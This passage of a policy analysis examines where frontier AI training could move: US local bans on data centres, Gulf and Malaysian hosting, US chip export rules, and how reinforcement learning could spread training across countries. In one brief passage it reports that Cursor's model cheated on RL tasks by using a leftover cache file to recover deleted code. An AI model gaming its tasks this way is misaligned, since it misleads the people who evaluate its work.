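The United States has most of the chips, but many Americans do not want data centres. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres on 3 November 2026 and backed restrictions or bans in all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Granville, Piqua and three other communities there banned data centres, and four more banned those that use over 25 MW. A Wisconsin measure requires a public vote on any development that costs more than $450 million. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

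The 25 MW limits restrict training much more than inference. A site just below the limit could hold about 22,000 H100-equivalents, only a quarter of what the nine-month run needs. But an inference company could build several such sites in different towns with little disadvantage.

These votes were part of a much larger movement. *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) counted 173 new American moratoriums on data centres in June 2026, up from eight in June 2025. Xinhua's *Data center backlash tests U.S. AI expansion* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area. The objections concern electricity bills, water, noise and land, so they would apply equally to data centres that don't run AI.

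A developer turned away by one town can usually try the next county before looking abroad. Opposition at state level is harder to avoid. According to 张 and 文 (2026), in *建不建数据中心，美国一道难题*, an article from China's state-run Global Times, 32 of 34 newly elected governors supported tighter rules on data centres, and 12 of them supported bans or moratoriums. Texas, which had courted the industry with a tax exemption, elected Gina Hinojosa. She had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions, according to Ruddock (2026) in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*.

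Congress has concentrated on costs. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill that would make AI data centres pay for all the power plants and grid connections they need, as 张 and 文 also report. These costs alone are unlikely to drive training abroad, because even doubling the electricity bill would add only about $50 million to the $1.3 billion run. A one-year moratorium could do much more damage, since it could leave a developer with chips and nowhere to run them.

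So far the opposition has slowed construction without stopping it. Goldman Sachs, cited by Xinhua, expected only 50–60% of the capacity planned for the next one to two years to open on time. But it also thought that the power demand of American data centres could rise from 31 gigawatts in 2025 to 66 in 2027.

Claims about whether the remainder will go abroad are still mostly predictions. *If America Doesn't Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?* (Barnes, 2026) suggests that technology companies may look to Latin America for a more accommodating environment. They may not find one there, since S&P Global's *Hyperscalers continue global data center expansion despite geopolitical tensions* (2026) found that public and government resistance had already stalled projects in Latin America and Europe. Six large providers still increased their number of cloud regions by 7% in 2025, nearly twice the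 pace of 2024, and Mexico and Indonesia gained two regions each. Microsoft has announced more than $10 billion of spending in four Gulf countries by 2030, which is about what Anthropic now spends on computing and infrastructure in one quarter.

The US government may also try to keep AI data centres in the country. In November 2026, *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* (Hale, 2026) reported that President Trump was looking to ban US firms from building them abroad. Such a ban would affect the companies that could afford a frontier training run abroad. If it covered only construction, they might still rent data centres from foreign owners.

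### Light AI rules and light building rules

A government can be permissive about data centres and strict about AI, or the reverse. Building and energy rules determine whether a company can build a data centre and connect it to power, while AI rules determine which models it may train or run there. A country could approve a gigawatt campus in six months but still require a licence for every large training run. Another could have no AI law but take five years to approve a substation.

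Most of the evidence on siting concerns construction and energy. Brookings lists energy, quick permits, subsidies and capital as the attractions of overseas hosts. A study of Google's data centres cited by Abungu and colleagues implied a preference for cold places with renewable energy and plenty of land. Neither list includes lenient AI rules. The European Union, despite its AI Act, had 27 of the 132 cloud regions with AI chips in 2025, one more than the United States. This is only weak evidence that AI rules don't affect siting, because the Act applies to companies that sell in the EU wherever their servers are, so a company that wants European customers would gain little by moving its servers elsewhere.

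Ordinary AI rules probably affect the choice of site less than a wait for power does. A two-month wait for a licence could cost a developer up to $280 million if the 85,000 chips sat idle. But the developer could use them for inference or small experiments in the meantime, which it couldn't do at a site without electricity.

No major AI country has yet imposed a hard cap on training, so we can infer little from past siting decisions about how developers would respond to one. A developer trying to avoid a cap would move only to a country without a similar limit. It would choose among those countries based on access to power, chips and capital, and on political risk.

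Countries that attract data centres now, for reasons unrelated to AI rules, would have a head start as havens later. If American moratoriums push a large campus to another country, its owner may intend it for cloud services and inference. If the United States then capped training, the host country could become a haven for training just by leaving its own rules unchanged, provided that the campus was large enough and the owner was free to use it for training.

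## What have willing host countries attracted so far?

The largest AI building programme outside the United States and China is in the Gulf. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, puts the plans of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar at 8–10 gigawatts (GW) of AI computing, but most of this has not been built yet. Malaysia and its neighbours have announced less, but they already host training for Chinese companies, which rent chips there that they cannot import.

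### Gulf projects, planned and running

In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest of its kind outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology.

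The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that costs $30 billion and has OpenAI and Oracle among its partners. Its first 200 MW were due to start in 2026, but EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described them as "expected" in late October. At OpenAI's ratio of 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, 200 MW could power about 180,000 H100-equivalents. That is twice what the nine-month frontier run needs, so the site could finish it in a little over four months. The full campus could power about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, three-quarters of what the five large American developers had combined at the end of 2025.

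The UAE may therefore soon have enough hardware in one place for frontier pretraining, but its partners mostly talk about inference. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said that the finished cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models, and G42's chief executive describes AI services as a possible export. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) describes agreements on public-sector uses of AI, which also concern deployment. It adds that funds in the region were discussing whether to join a $20–30 billion financing round for OpenAI. If they join, OpenAI could spend their money on training anywhere.

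Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in November 2025 that the company had the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE and US licences to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. An H100 is about three times as fast as an A100, so together they would equal roughly 26,000 H100s, less than a third of what the nine-month run needs. Smith said Microsoft used the chips to offer customers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, which is also inference.

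Saudi Arabia's main project is Humain, an AI company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Soliman gives its target as 1.9 GW by 2030. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reported in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* that by September 2026 Humain planned more than 6 GW and said it was on schedule. It was also trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors. At Soliman's figure of $30–50 billion per gigawatt, 6 GW would cost $180–300 billion, and $2.5 billion would pay for 50–80 MW. Loans and state money could add much more to that sum, but Humain clearly still has to find most of its financing.

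Humain also has American partners. In November 2025 it announced a 500 MW data centre with xAI, which would offer its Grok models in Saudi Arabia. Groq, an American maker of inference chips that is unrelated to xAI, already had a data centre in Dammam. In August 2025 Groq and Humain began serving OpenAI's open-weight models from inside the country.

| Project | Announced | Reported as operating | Main known use |
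|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus, including Stargate UAE | 5 GW | none by late October 2026; 200 MW due that year | inference |
| Microsoft in the UAE | about 26,000 H100-equivalents | about 7,000 in November 2025 | inference |
| Humain's own sites | over 6 GW | a small part, including Groq's chips | inference |
| Humain and xAI | 500 MW | none | inference, perhaps training |

Neither country controls the supply of chips for these sites. In late 2025 the United States approved exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to G42 and Humain on condition that both met strict security and reporting requirements, according to *If Compute is the New Oil*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. Power could also become a limit. Zanon (2026) reports in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the full Abu Dhabi campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current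 demand.

### After the Iranian strikes

In March 2026 Iran damaged three Amazon data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The Straits Times reported that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still not back to normal six months later. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and included a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed that it is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and had already been attacked by Iran.

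Four people have since told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that the UAE would probably replace the single 26-square-kilometre campus with a network of data centres across the country. Officials were also considering missile and drone interceptors, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, with the most sensitive military data stored inside mountains. The first phase of the campus would continue with some extra protection. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review, which does not contradict the report. Reuters could not establish how close the UAE was to a decision or how much the changes would add to the cost.

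Splitting the campus into smaller sites would do little harm to inference, but the effect on pretraining would depend on the size of each site. With five 1 GW sites, each could host a training run ten times as large as the biggest known one if the developer took nine months over it. With fifty 100 MW sites, each would be barely large enough for today's biggest known run, and within a year would be too small for the largest runs.

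Soliman, a fellow at the Middle East Institute in Washington, argues that the strikes changed none of the Gulf's real advantages. Its governments can invest for decades without worrying about quarterly results, its energy is cheap and plentiful, and it is close to users in South Asia and East Africa. Brookfield, a large investment company, confirmed after the strikes that its $20 billion data centre partnership with Qatar would go ahead. Soliman also cites the region's air defence record. By 6 May, Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones, and about 95% of them hit nothing.

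That success rate is less reassuring for a single very valuable site. If each drone independently has a 5% chance of getting through, an attack with 20 drones has about a 64% chance of at least one hit. Geography is also a weaker advantage than Soliman suggests. A request from India takes 25–40 milliseconds to reach the Gulf and return, compared with 150–200 for a server in Virginia, but the difference matters mainly for voice services. Capital is the strongest of the three advantages. According to Soliman, Gulf governments often fund projects themselves, so the American partner loses much less if a drone hits the site. Even so, some American companies were waiting to see how the war ended before committing.

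### Chinese developers in South-East Asia

The engineers who carried their data to Malaysia in suitcases were part of a large business in renting computing power abroad. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that China rents 23% of its computing power abroad in 2026 and could rent 32% by 2027. About two-thirds of this demand goes to South-East Asia, which would put roughly 15% of China's computing power there.

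Nobody publishes a list of tenants, so Garcia Herrero, an economist, estimated how much of the region's capacity serves Chinese companies. In Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, 32% of operating capacity has a known owner or tenant linked to China. The share is above 45% in Malaysia and Thailand. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the figure for all four countries would be 63%. These percentages are a poor guide to how much Chinese AI training takes place in the region, because they include data centres with no AI chips and a Chinese owner may have non-Chinese customers.

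Part of South-East Asia's appeal was political. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, describes a region that professed neutrality and offered a place where American computing could serve Chinese demand. The hosts needed no special AI law. They had land and electricity, American chips could enter, and their governments did not stop Chinese customers from renting those chips.

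The one run that outsiders can describe in detail was well short of the frontier. If each of the engineers' 300 or so servers had eight chips as fast as the H100, the cluster's 2,400 or so chips could have performed about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP in nine months of continuous work, or 3% of the largest known training run. Some other arrangements were probably larger. The New York Times found that a company called Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, a finding that appeared alongside a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Banks were also preparing to finance much more. According to Garcia Herrero, 15 Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion, or 64% of a loan to ByteDance, reportedly for data centres in the region.

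A US rule has threatened this arrangement since 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to businesses with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under US arms embargo. The rule applies worldwide and treats linked data centres as one. Data centres that already serve such customers must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or face restrictions on future chips. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, expects to go a year or longer between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all its overseas computing.

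"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, on an earlier US rule, equates 790 million units with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, so the new threshold is about 760 chips. With that many, a Chinese company could finish the 470-chip-hour fine-tuning job in under 40 minutes, but the frontier run would take 84 years. On newer hardware, the threshold equals about four racks of GB200 chips, which could give 14 million people ten short answers a day. The rule makes large training runs much harder to place abroad but still allows ordinary fine-tuning and a fair amount of inference. However, the threshold applies to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined, and Garcia Herrero considers it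 low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

Moonshot's estimate shows roughly how much a foreign host matters to a developer that cannot get enough chips at home. Losing the host would cut its pace of major releases by at least half, but Moonshot could still build models. The evidence is thin because it is one company's internal expectation, passed on anonymously. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of the Reuters report, adds that Moonshot rents the computing for its training and prefers overseas providers, so it is more exposed than a company with its own data centres.

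A developer without enough chips to train a new base model can still improve an old one. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November. The new rule could delay it until 2027, although one person told Reuters that American developers' safeguards against distillation had already delayed it. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5. Z.ai says GLM-5.4 can match much larger models.

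The rule has also left Asian data centres looking for new customers. The Business Times reports that they are sounding out American ones. The rule favours these customers because a buyer headquartered in the United States does not need the new licence that others need for chips in Malaysia and its neighbours. The hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell 7% in November, to $7.19. That could be an early sign of Chinese customers leaving, but a few weeks of prices are weak evidence. Much also depends on talks between Washington and Beijing, whose trade truce ends on 10 January 2027.

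### President Trump's threatened tax

The day after the rule took effect, President Trump threatened American companies with "a tremendous tax" if they built data centres in other countries. He told reporters that China would otherwise "take all of them", according to Associated Press' *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (2026). He acknowledged that he had not yet told his officials about the plan. Mollman (2026), in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*, reports that Trump said his administration would not let a proposed data centre in Finland proceed. He gave no rate or start date for the tax and did not list the companies it would affect. No public order, bill or draft rule had followed by early December 2026.

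The threat contradicts other American policy. The November rule makes it easier for American companies than for others to put chips in South-East Asia, while the tax would penalise American companies for building there. Trump also attended the unveiling of the Abu Dhabi campus.

A tax on building might also not cover the Abu Dhabi campus, where an American developer could rent space from G42. If it did, a 10% tax on a $30 billion cluster would come to $3 billion, more than twice the rental cost of the frontier run. That would probably deter a company that only wanted cheaper power, but a developer facing a hard cap at home might pay it because it otherwise couldn't train the model at all.

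### Has anyone pretrained a leading model elsewhere?

No developer is publicly known to have pretrained a leading model outside the United States and China. The public record is incomplete, because developers seldom disclose where they train their models, and some, such as Google, have data centres in many countries. But the best-known models from other countries have all used much less computing power than frontier models, and some were trained outside their developers' home countries.

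Mistral, a French company, is the most prominent developer outside the two leading countries. It trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, which calculate at about the same speed as H100s. Even a nine-month run at 25% utilisation would have used about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, less than 4% of Grok 4's total. Although Mistral is based in France, the chips it uses may be elsewhere. In the paper on its first model, Mistral 7B, the company thanked CoreWeave, an American cloud provider, and the operators of Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy.

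The UAE has produced several models. The largest of the early ones was Falcon 180B, released in 2023 by the Technology Innovation Institute, a state research centre in Abu Dhabi. The institute trained the 180-billion-parameter model on 3.5 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP by the training formula. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, released earlier that year, is more than five times as high. The institute used up to 4,096 A100 chips on Amazon's cloud, which rents out chips in many countries.

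Other Emirati models provide even less evidence about the UAE as a host. G42 and its partners trained Jais, an Arabic and English model, on a supercomputer in California. K2 Think, a reasoning model that G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released in 2025, was built on an open-weight Alibaba model, so its developers needed only post-training. In both cases, the UAE had money and researchers, and it got the model without hosting a large pretraining run.

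Chinese developers in South-East Asia are the most likely exception. They build some of the strongest open-weight models, which take much less computing to train than frontier American models. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 2025, uses 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 3.3 million chip-hours. Moonshot probably trained it in China, because it used H800s, a chip that Nvidia designed for sale there. But a cluster of 2,400 chips, like the one rented in Malaysia, could pretrain a model of that class in two months. Even the 760 chips that the new US rule allows could do it in six months, if one company had them all to itself.

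None of the reports on Moonshot, Alibaba or ByteDance says whether the work abroad was pretraining from scratch, reinforcement learning or further training of an existing model. Only pretraining from scratch would break a cap on frontier pretraining.

### Why did the developers come?

Government money explains the Gulf's appeal better than cheap power does. Halving the price of electricity would save only about $25 million on the frontier run, while a government that pays for most of a $30 billion cluster gives its partner a thousand times as much. According to CSIS, slow permits and overloaded grids in the United States also add pressure to build abroad.

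CSIS also credits the Gulf states with a "more accommodating regulatory environment" than the United States. Its main example is the "digital embassy", a proposal by the UAE and Saudi Arabia to let foreign governments and companies keep data and systems in the Gulf under their own national laws. That would suit a bank or ministry that is afraid of Emirati law, but it wouldn't help a developer escape a limit in its own country, because that country's laws would still apply.

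Chinese developers went to South-East Asia for chips, and this is the closest real case to a haven, although they were avoiding an American restriction. The Bureau of Industry and Security presents the November rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. The strictness of Malaysia's AI rules had little to do with the developers' move.

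No developer is known to have moved a training run to any of these countries to avoid a limit on AI development. The Chinese case does show that companies will go abroad for chips they cannot get at home, and that such a host depends heavily on its suppliers. The United States could make Malaysia less useful to Chinese developers by changing the terms of chip exports, even if Malaysia changed none of its own laws.

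## Is post-training still a small step after pretraining?

A cap on large pretraining runs would once have covered almost all the computing that went into a frontier model. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that reinforcement learning, a post-training method, added about 1% to the cost of training the first reasoning models, which work through problems in steps before answering. Some developers now use more computing for post-training than for pretraining. If country A capped only pretraining, such a developer could pretrain a modest model within the cap and then do most of the computing wherever it found chips.

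### How reinforcement learning uses chips

Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor, has described its RL in unusual detail. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) covers a programming model that the company released in March 2026. In each round of RL, the system picks a task, such as a vague bug report about a real piece of software. The model makes a group of separate attempts at it, in which it can read and edit files, run commands and search the web. A grader scores each attempt for correctness, brevity and good engineering practice. The training algorithm then compares the scores within the group:

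Advantage of an attempt = its score − the group's average score

Suppose the model attempts a task eight times. Two attempts pass and score 1, and six fail and score 0. The average score is 0.25, so each pass has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the choices in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. Developers therefore need a steady supply of tasks that the model can solve only sometimes.

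In reinforcement learning (RL), a model can generate hundreds of thousands of tokens in one attempt at a task and receive a single score, whereas in pretraining it is scored on its prediction of every token. Ord estimates that RL gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information from each FLOP as pretraining does.

RL can consist mostly of inference even though learning from the attempts takes more operations than generating them. By the formulas for counting operations, generation takes two operations per parameter for each token and learning takes six. But learning usually uses chips better, because the algorithm can process all the tokens of a finished attempt together. During generation the model produces one token at a time, so the chips often wait for memory. If chips reach 25% of their peak speed while learning and 5% while generating (the 5% is only an assumption), generation takes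 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 units of chip time and learning takes 6 ÷ 0.25 = 24, so inference makes up about 62% of the total. If half the attempts are useless because their whole group got the same score, inference makes up 77%.

### Why the attempts can run far apart

The chips that generate one attempt do not need to exchange data with those generating another. They receive the current weights and a task, and send back text. The chips that update the weights still need fast links because they have to combine their results at every step, as in pretraining.

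Cursor took advantage of this by splitting its system into separate services for training, inference, evaluation and the simulated computers the model works on. The main run used AI chips in three regions and ordinary processors in four, with inference clusters in both the United States and Europe. After each training step, the training cluster uploaded the changes in the weights to ordinary cloud storage and each inference cluster downloaded them, so the inference clusters never needed a direct connection to the training cluster.

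This works because each step changes the weights only slightly. For Composer 2, which has about a trillion parameters, the compressed changes came to a few gigabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can send 5 gigabytes in four seconds, while a full 500-gigabyte copy would take nearly seven minutes. Some delay is harmless because attempts can last many minutes. But if the weights have changed too much in the meantime, the attempts come from an outdated model and training can become unstable. Cursor reduced that problem by letting the inference clusters switch to newer weights mid-attempt.

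RL also needs tasks and graders, which a developer can write or buy. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, count more than 35 companies that sell practice environments. A mock-up of a website costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. At that price, 500 would cost only $10 million. Kourabi and Patel also think Surge, a large American data supplier, sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai. A developer in a haven could probably buy much of this material from abroad.

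### How fast has post-training grown?

According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came from post-training alone. OpenAI has not disclosed which base models it used, but the claim fits Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

The growth has been uneven. Kourabi and Patel put post-training at under 5% of pretraining compute for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch, and at around 5% for Alibaba's Qwen models in early 2026. But Ord cites a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 that suggests RL compute had caught up with pretraining compute. If half of Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP was RL, its RL used more than six times as much compute as the entire training of Llama 3.1 405B.

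Cursor has gone further. It says it scaled up RL more than 20-fold for Composer 1.5, the model before Composer 2. Digital Applied, a vendor's blog, adds that Composer 1.5's post-training took more compute than its base model's pretraining. That is easier with a small base model than with a frontier one, but Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that 85% of the compute for that model, which has a trillion-parameter base, went into additional training and RL.

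| Model | Post-training as a share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|
| First reasoning models | about 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch | probably under 5% |
| Qwen, early 2026 | about 5% |
| Grok 4 | about 100% |
| Composer 1.5 | over 100% |
| Composer 2.5 | about 570%, including further pretraining on code |

### Composer 2 and 2.5

Cursor built Composer 2 on an existing open-weight model instead of pretraining its own. It tested several and chose Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. In a statement reproduced in Willison (2026), Moonshot confirmed that Cursor used the model through the American hosting company Fireworks AI under a commercial agreement.

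Cursor first continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on a large dataset of mostly code. Most of this stage used passages of up to 32,000 tokens, followed by a shorter phase with passages of up to 256,000 and a little supervised fine-tuning. Large-scale RL came next. Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, also started from Kimi K2.5 and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks. In one type, an agent deletes a feature from working software, and the model has to rebuild it so that the original tests pass.

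The model sometimes cheated on these tasks. In one case Cursor describes, the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out the deleted code. Scaling RL includes monitoring for such tricks, so it needs skilled staff as well as chips.

Composer 2.5 came close to the leading models of the time on some tests. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Multilingual consists of bugs to fix in several programming languages.

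| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 47.3% | 61.7% | 69.3% | 69.4% | 82.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.7% | 79.8% | 80.5% | 77.8% |

The Kimi scores come from Cursor's own test setup. In Moonshot's setup, Kimi K2.5 scored 73.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which would make Composer 2's gain on that test negligible. Results for Composer 2.5 also vary with the tester. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third among coding agents. But *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026), published by Cursor's competitor Cognition, reports that it scored only 25.6% on Cognition's FrontierCode test, against 38.5% for Opus 4.7 and 43.0% for GPT-5.5.

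Frontier models also improved quickly. By July, Cursor listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at up to 72.9% on CursorBench, a test made from its engineers' real work, and Composer 2.5 at 63.2%. Composer 2.5 cost $0.55 per task, and Fable 5 cost $18.02 at its highest setting.

Cursor has not published the FLOP behind Composer 2.5, but its 85% share of the compute allows a rough estimate. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2, which has the same number of active parameters, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain. If Kimi K2.5 took as much, Composer 2.5's total was about 2 × 10^25, of which Cursor added 1.7 × 10^25. A post on X, *cursor is at frontier scale, both in terms of performance and compute* (elie, 2026), gives a higher estimate. It equates the compute budget to pretraining a model with 200 billion active parameters on 56 trillion tokens, which is 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP by the training formula. These estimates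 put the total at 4% to 13% of the largest known run. Cursor's share would have cost between $40 million and $140 million if its training ran as efficiently as pretraining, and more at the lower efficiency of RL.

### Does more RL still pay?

Ord's main evidence is a pair of charts from OpenAI's launch of o1, showing scores on AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Giving the model 100 times as much inference raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. RL therefore needed about twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain, so matching the gain from 100 times the inference would take 10,000 times the RL. OpenAI's o3 roughly fits this pattern, since a 10,000-fold increase in RL across o1 and o3 raised the score from 26% to 88%.

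Early increases in RL were still good value because RL cost so little compared with pretraining. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds only 9% to the total. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps another 10- or 100-fold increase before cheap RL scaling ended. After that, most further gains would have to come from longer reasoning, which developers pay for every time someone uses the model.

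Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL helps largely by making longer outputs useful, but argues that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls by very roughly 5–10 times a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Because GPT-5.2 has a higher price per token, the cost fell threefold over those eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI acknowledges that small models trained on larger ones' outputs may do better on tests than in real work, which would exaggerate the trend.

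Epoch AI also considers Ord's 10,000-fold figure weak because it depends on a few points from charts whose scales OpenAI had removed. Ord's paper includes a later version with relative numbers, which partly answers that complaint. The more serious problem is that the figure describes OpenAI's early RL methods, when the company had little reason to make them efficient. In one study that Epoch AI cites, a better RL method improved scores more than twice as steeply as a common one, although at a much smaller scale.

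Results from 2026 support Epoch AI on both costs and methods, though none measures how much RL a given gain requires. Pan and colleagues trained SWE-1.7 from Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which had already undergone extensive RL, and raised its FrontierCode score from 30.1% to 42.3%. They took this as evidence against a "post-training ceiling". Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) applied RL to another open-weight model and raised its average score on six tests of office work by 4.1 points, while the model generated 6.5% fewer tokens. Gains therefore do not always require longer outputs, at least when the starting model can already reason.

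Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports more mixed results. RL on the newer Kimi K3 raised its FrontierCode score from 44.2% to 50.0%, less than half of SWE-1.7's gain. The smaller gain might reflect a stronger starting model or a different training run, but Cognition gives no compute figures to show which. SWE-2 came within about three points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on this test. Post-training also improved Kimi K3 on the harder Terminal-Bench 4 but left most of the gap to GPT-6 Astra, which scored 57.9% to SWE-2's 27.3%.

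### Pretraining is growing again

Pretraining paused for practical reasons. In 2025, Transformer cited an estimate that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of that year, and that a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied about half of them for three months. RL offered similar gains for far less compute. Transformer expected pretraining to become attractive again once developers had more chips and RL no longer took so little compute.

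Several signs suggest that this has happened. According to Kourabi and Patel, by January 2026 OpenAI had fixed its problems with pretraining, and Google, Anthropic and xAI had made significant gains by scaling it up. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as Kimi K2.5.

Cursor also turned to pretraining. When it announced a partnership with SpaceX, it said a shortage of computing had held back its training. In June, 机器之心's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor掏出新模型* (2026) reported that Cursor had announced a model with more than 1.5 trillion parameters, pretrained on over 100,000 chips. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* puts the model's training compute at 10–20 times that of earlier Cursor models. The partnership's first model, Grok 4.5, came out in July (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). SpaceX completed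 its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026).

Cursor may have wanted to stop depending on Moonshot, but it also had technical reasons to pretrain. Before Composer 2's main run, Cursor's researchers gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of further pretraining, then put each version through identical RL. The versions that predicted code better after pretraining also scored higher in RL. More pretraining can therefore make later RL more effective, so a developer with enough chips has reason to do both.

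### The "pretraining frontier"

In early 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* argued that the end of pretraining growth would undermine laws based on it. Big pretraining runs are convenient for regulators because only a few companies can afford them, the chips and power are visible, and more computing gives roughly predictable improvements. But the supply of text is limited, by one estimate to about 300 trillion tokens. If more pretraining stopped helping, the leaders would reach a ceiling, the "pretraining frontier", and other companies would catch up. Chips would become easier to get because the leaders would need fewer for pretraining. Regulators would then face many companies improving models in less predictable ways.

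The paper also considers a "return to scale", in which developers find new ways to use computing power to make models more capable, such as longer reasoning, synthetic data and automated research. Companies with the most chips would then keep their advantage.

The second scenario fits 2026 better. Chips have not become plentiful, pretraining has resumed, and RL has also become a major use of computing. But the laws do have the weak point described in the first scenario. OpenAI improved its models for 18 months without a new base model, and a limit that covered only pretraining would have missed all of those improvements.

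### Could a very large RL run move abroad?

Suppose a developer does 5 × 10^26 FLOP of RL, as much compute as the largest known training run. A quarter of the operations generate attempts, with chips running at 5% of their peak speed, and the rest go into learning, at 25%. This takes about 1.1 billion H100-hours, twice as many as pretraining of the same size, but fewer of the chips have to be in the same place.

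| Work of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in nine months | Pretraining | RL |
|---|---|---|
| H100s in total | 85,000 | 171,000 |
| H100s that need fast links to one another | 85,000 | 64,000 |
| Power for those chips | 95 MW | 70 MW |
| H100s that can be elsewhere | none | 107,000, or about twelve 10 MW sites |

A haven that hosted both the learning and the attempts would need nearly 190 MW, about the size of the first part of Stargate UAE. If it hosted only the learning, it would need 70 MW, and the attempts could run in other countries, even in country A if its rule applied only where the weights change. A country with a single 10 MW site would need about five years to do the learning, but it could generate a twelfth of the attempts.

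Spreading the attempts across many sites also spreads copies of the weights, so a frontier developer worried about theft might prefer a few large sites. But ordinary use of a model can also supply attempts. Cursor serves new versions of Composer to its customers, uses their reactions as scores and releases an improved version several times a day. A country that hosts such a service also hosts part of the training, and an inspector who looked only at the chips would find it hard to tell training from deployment.

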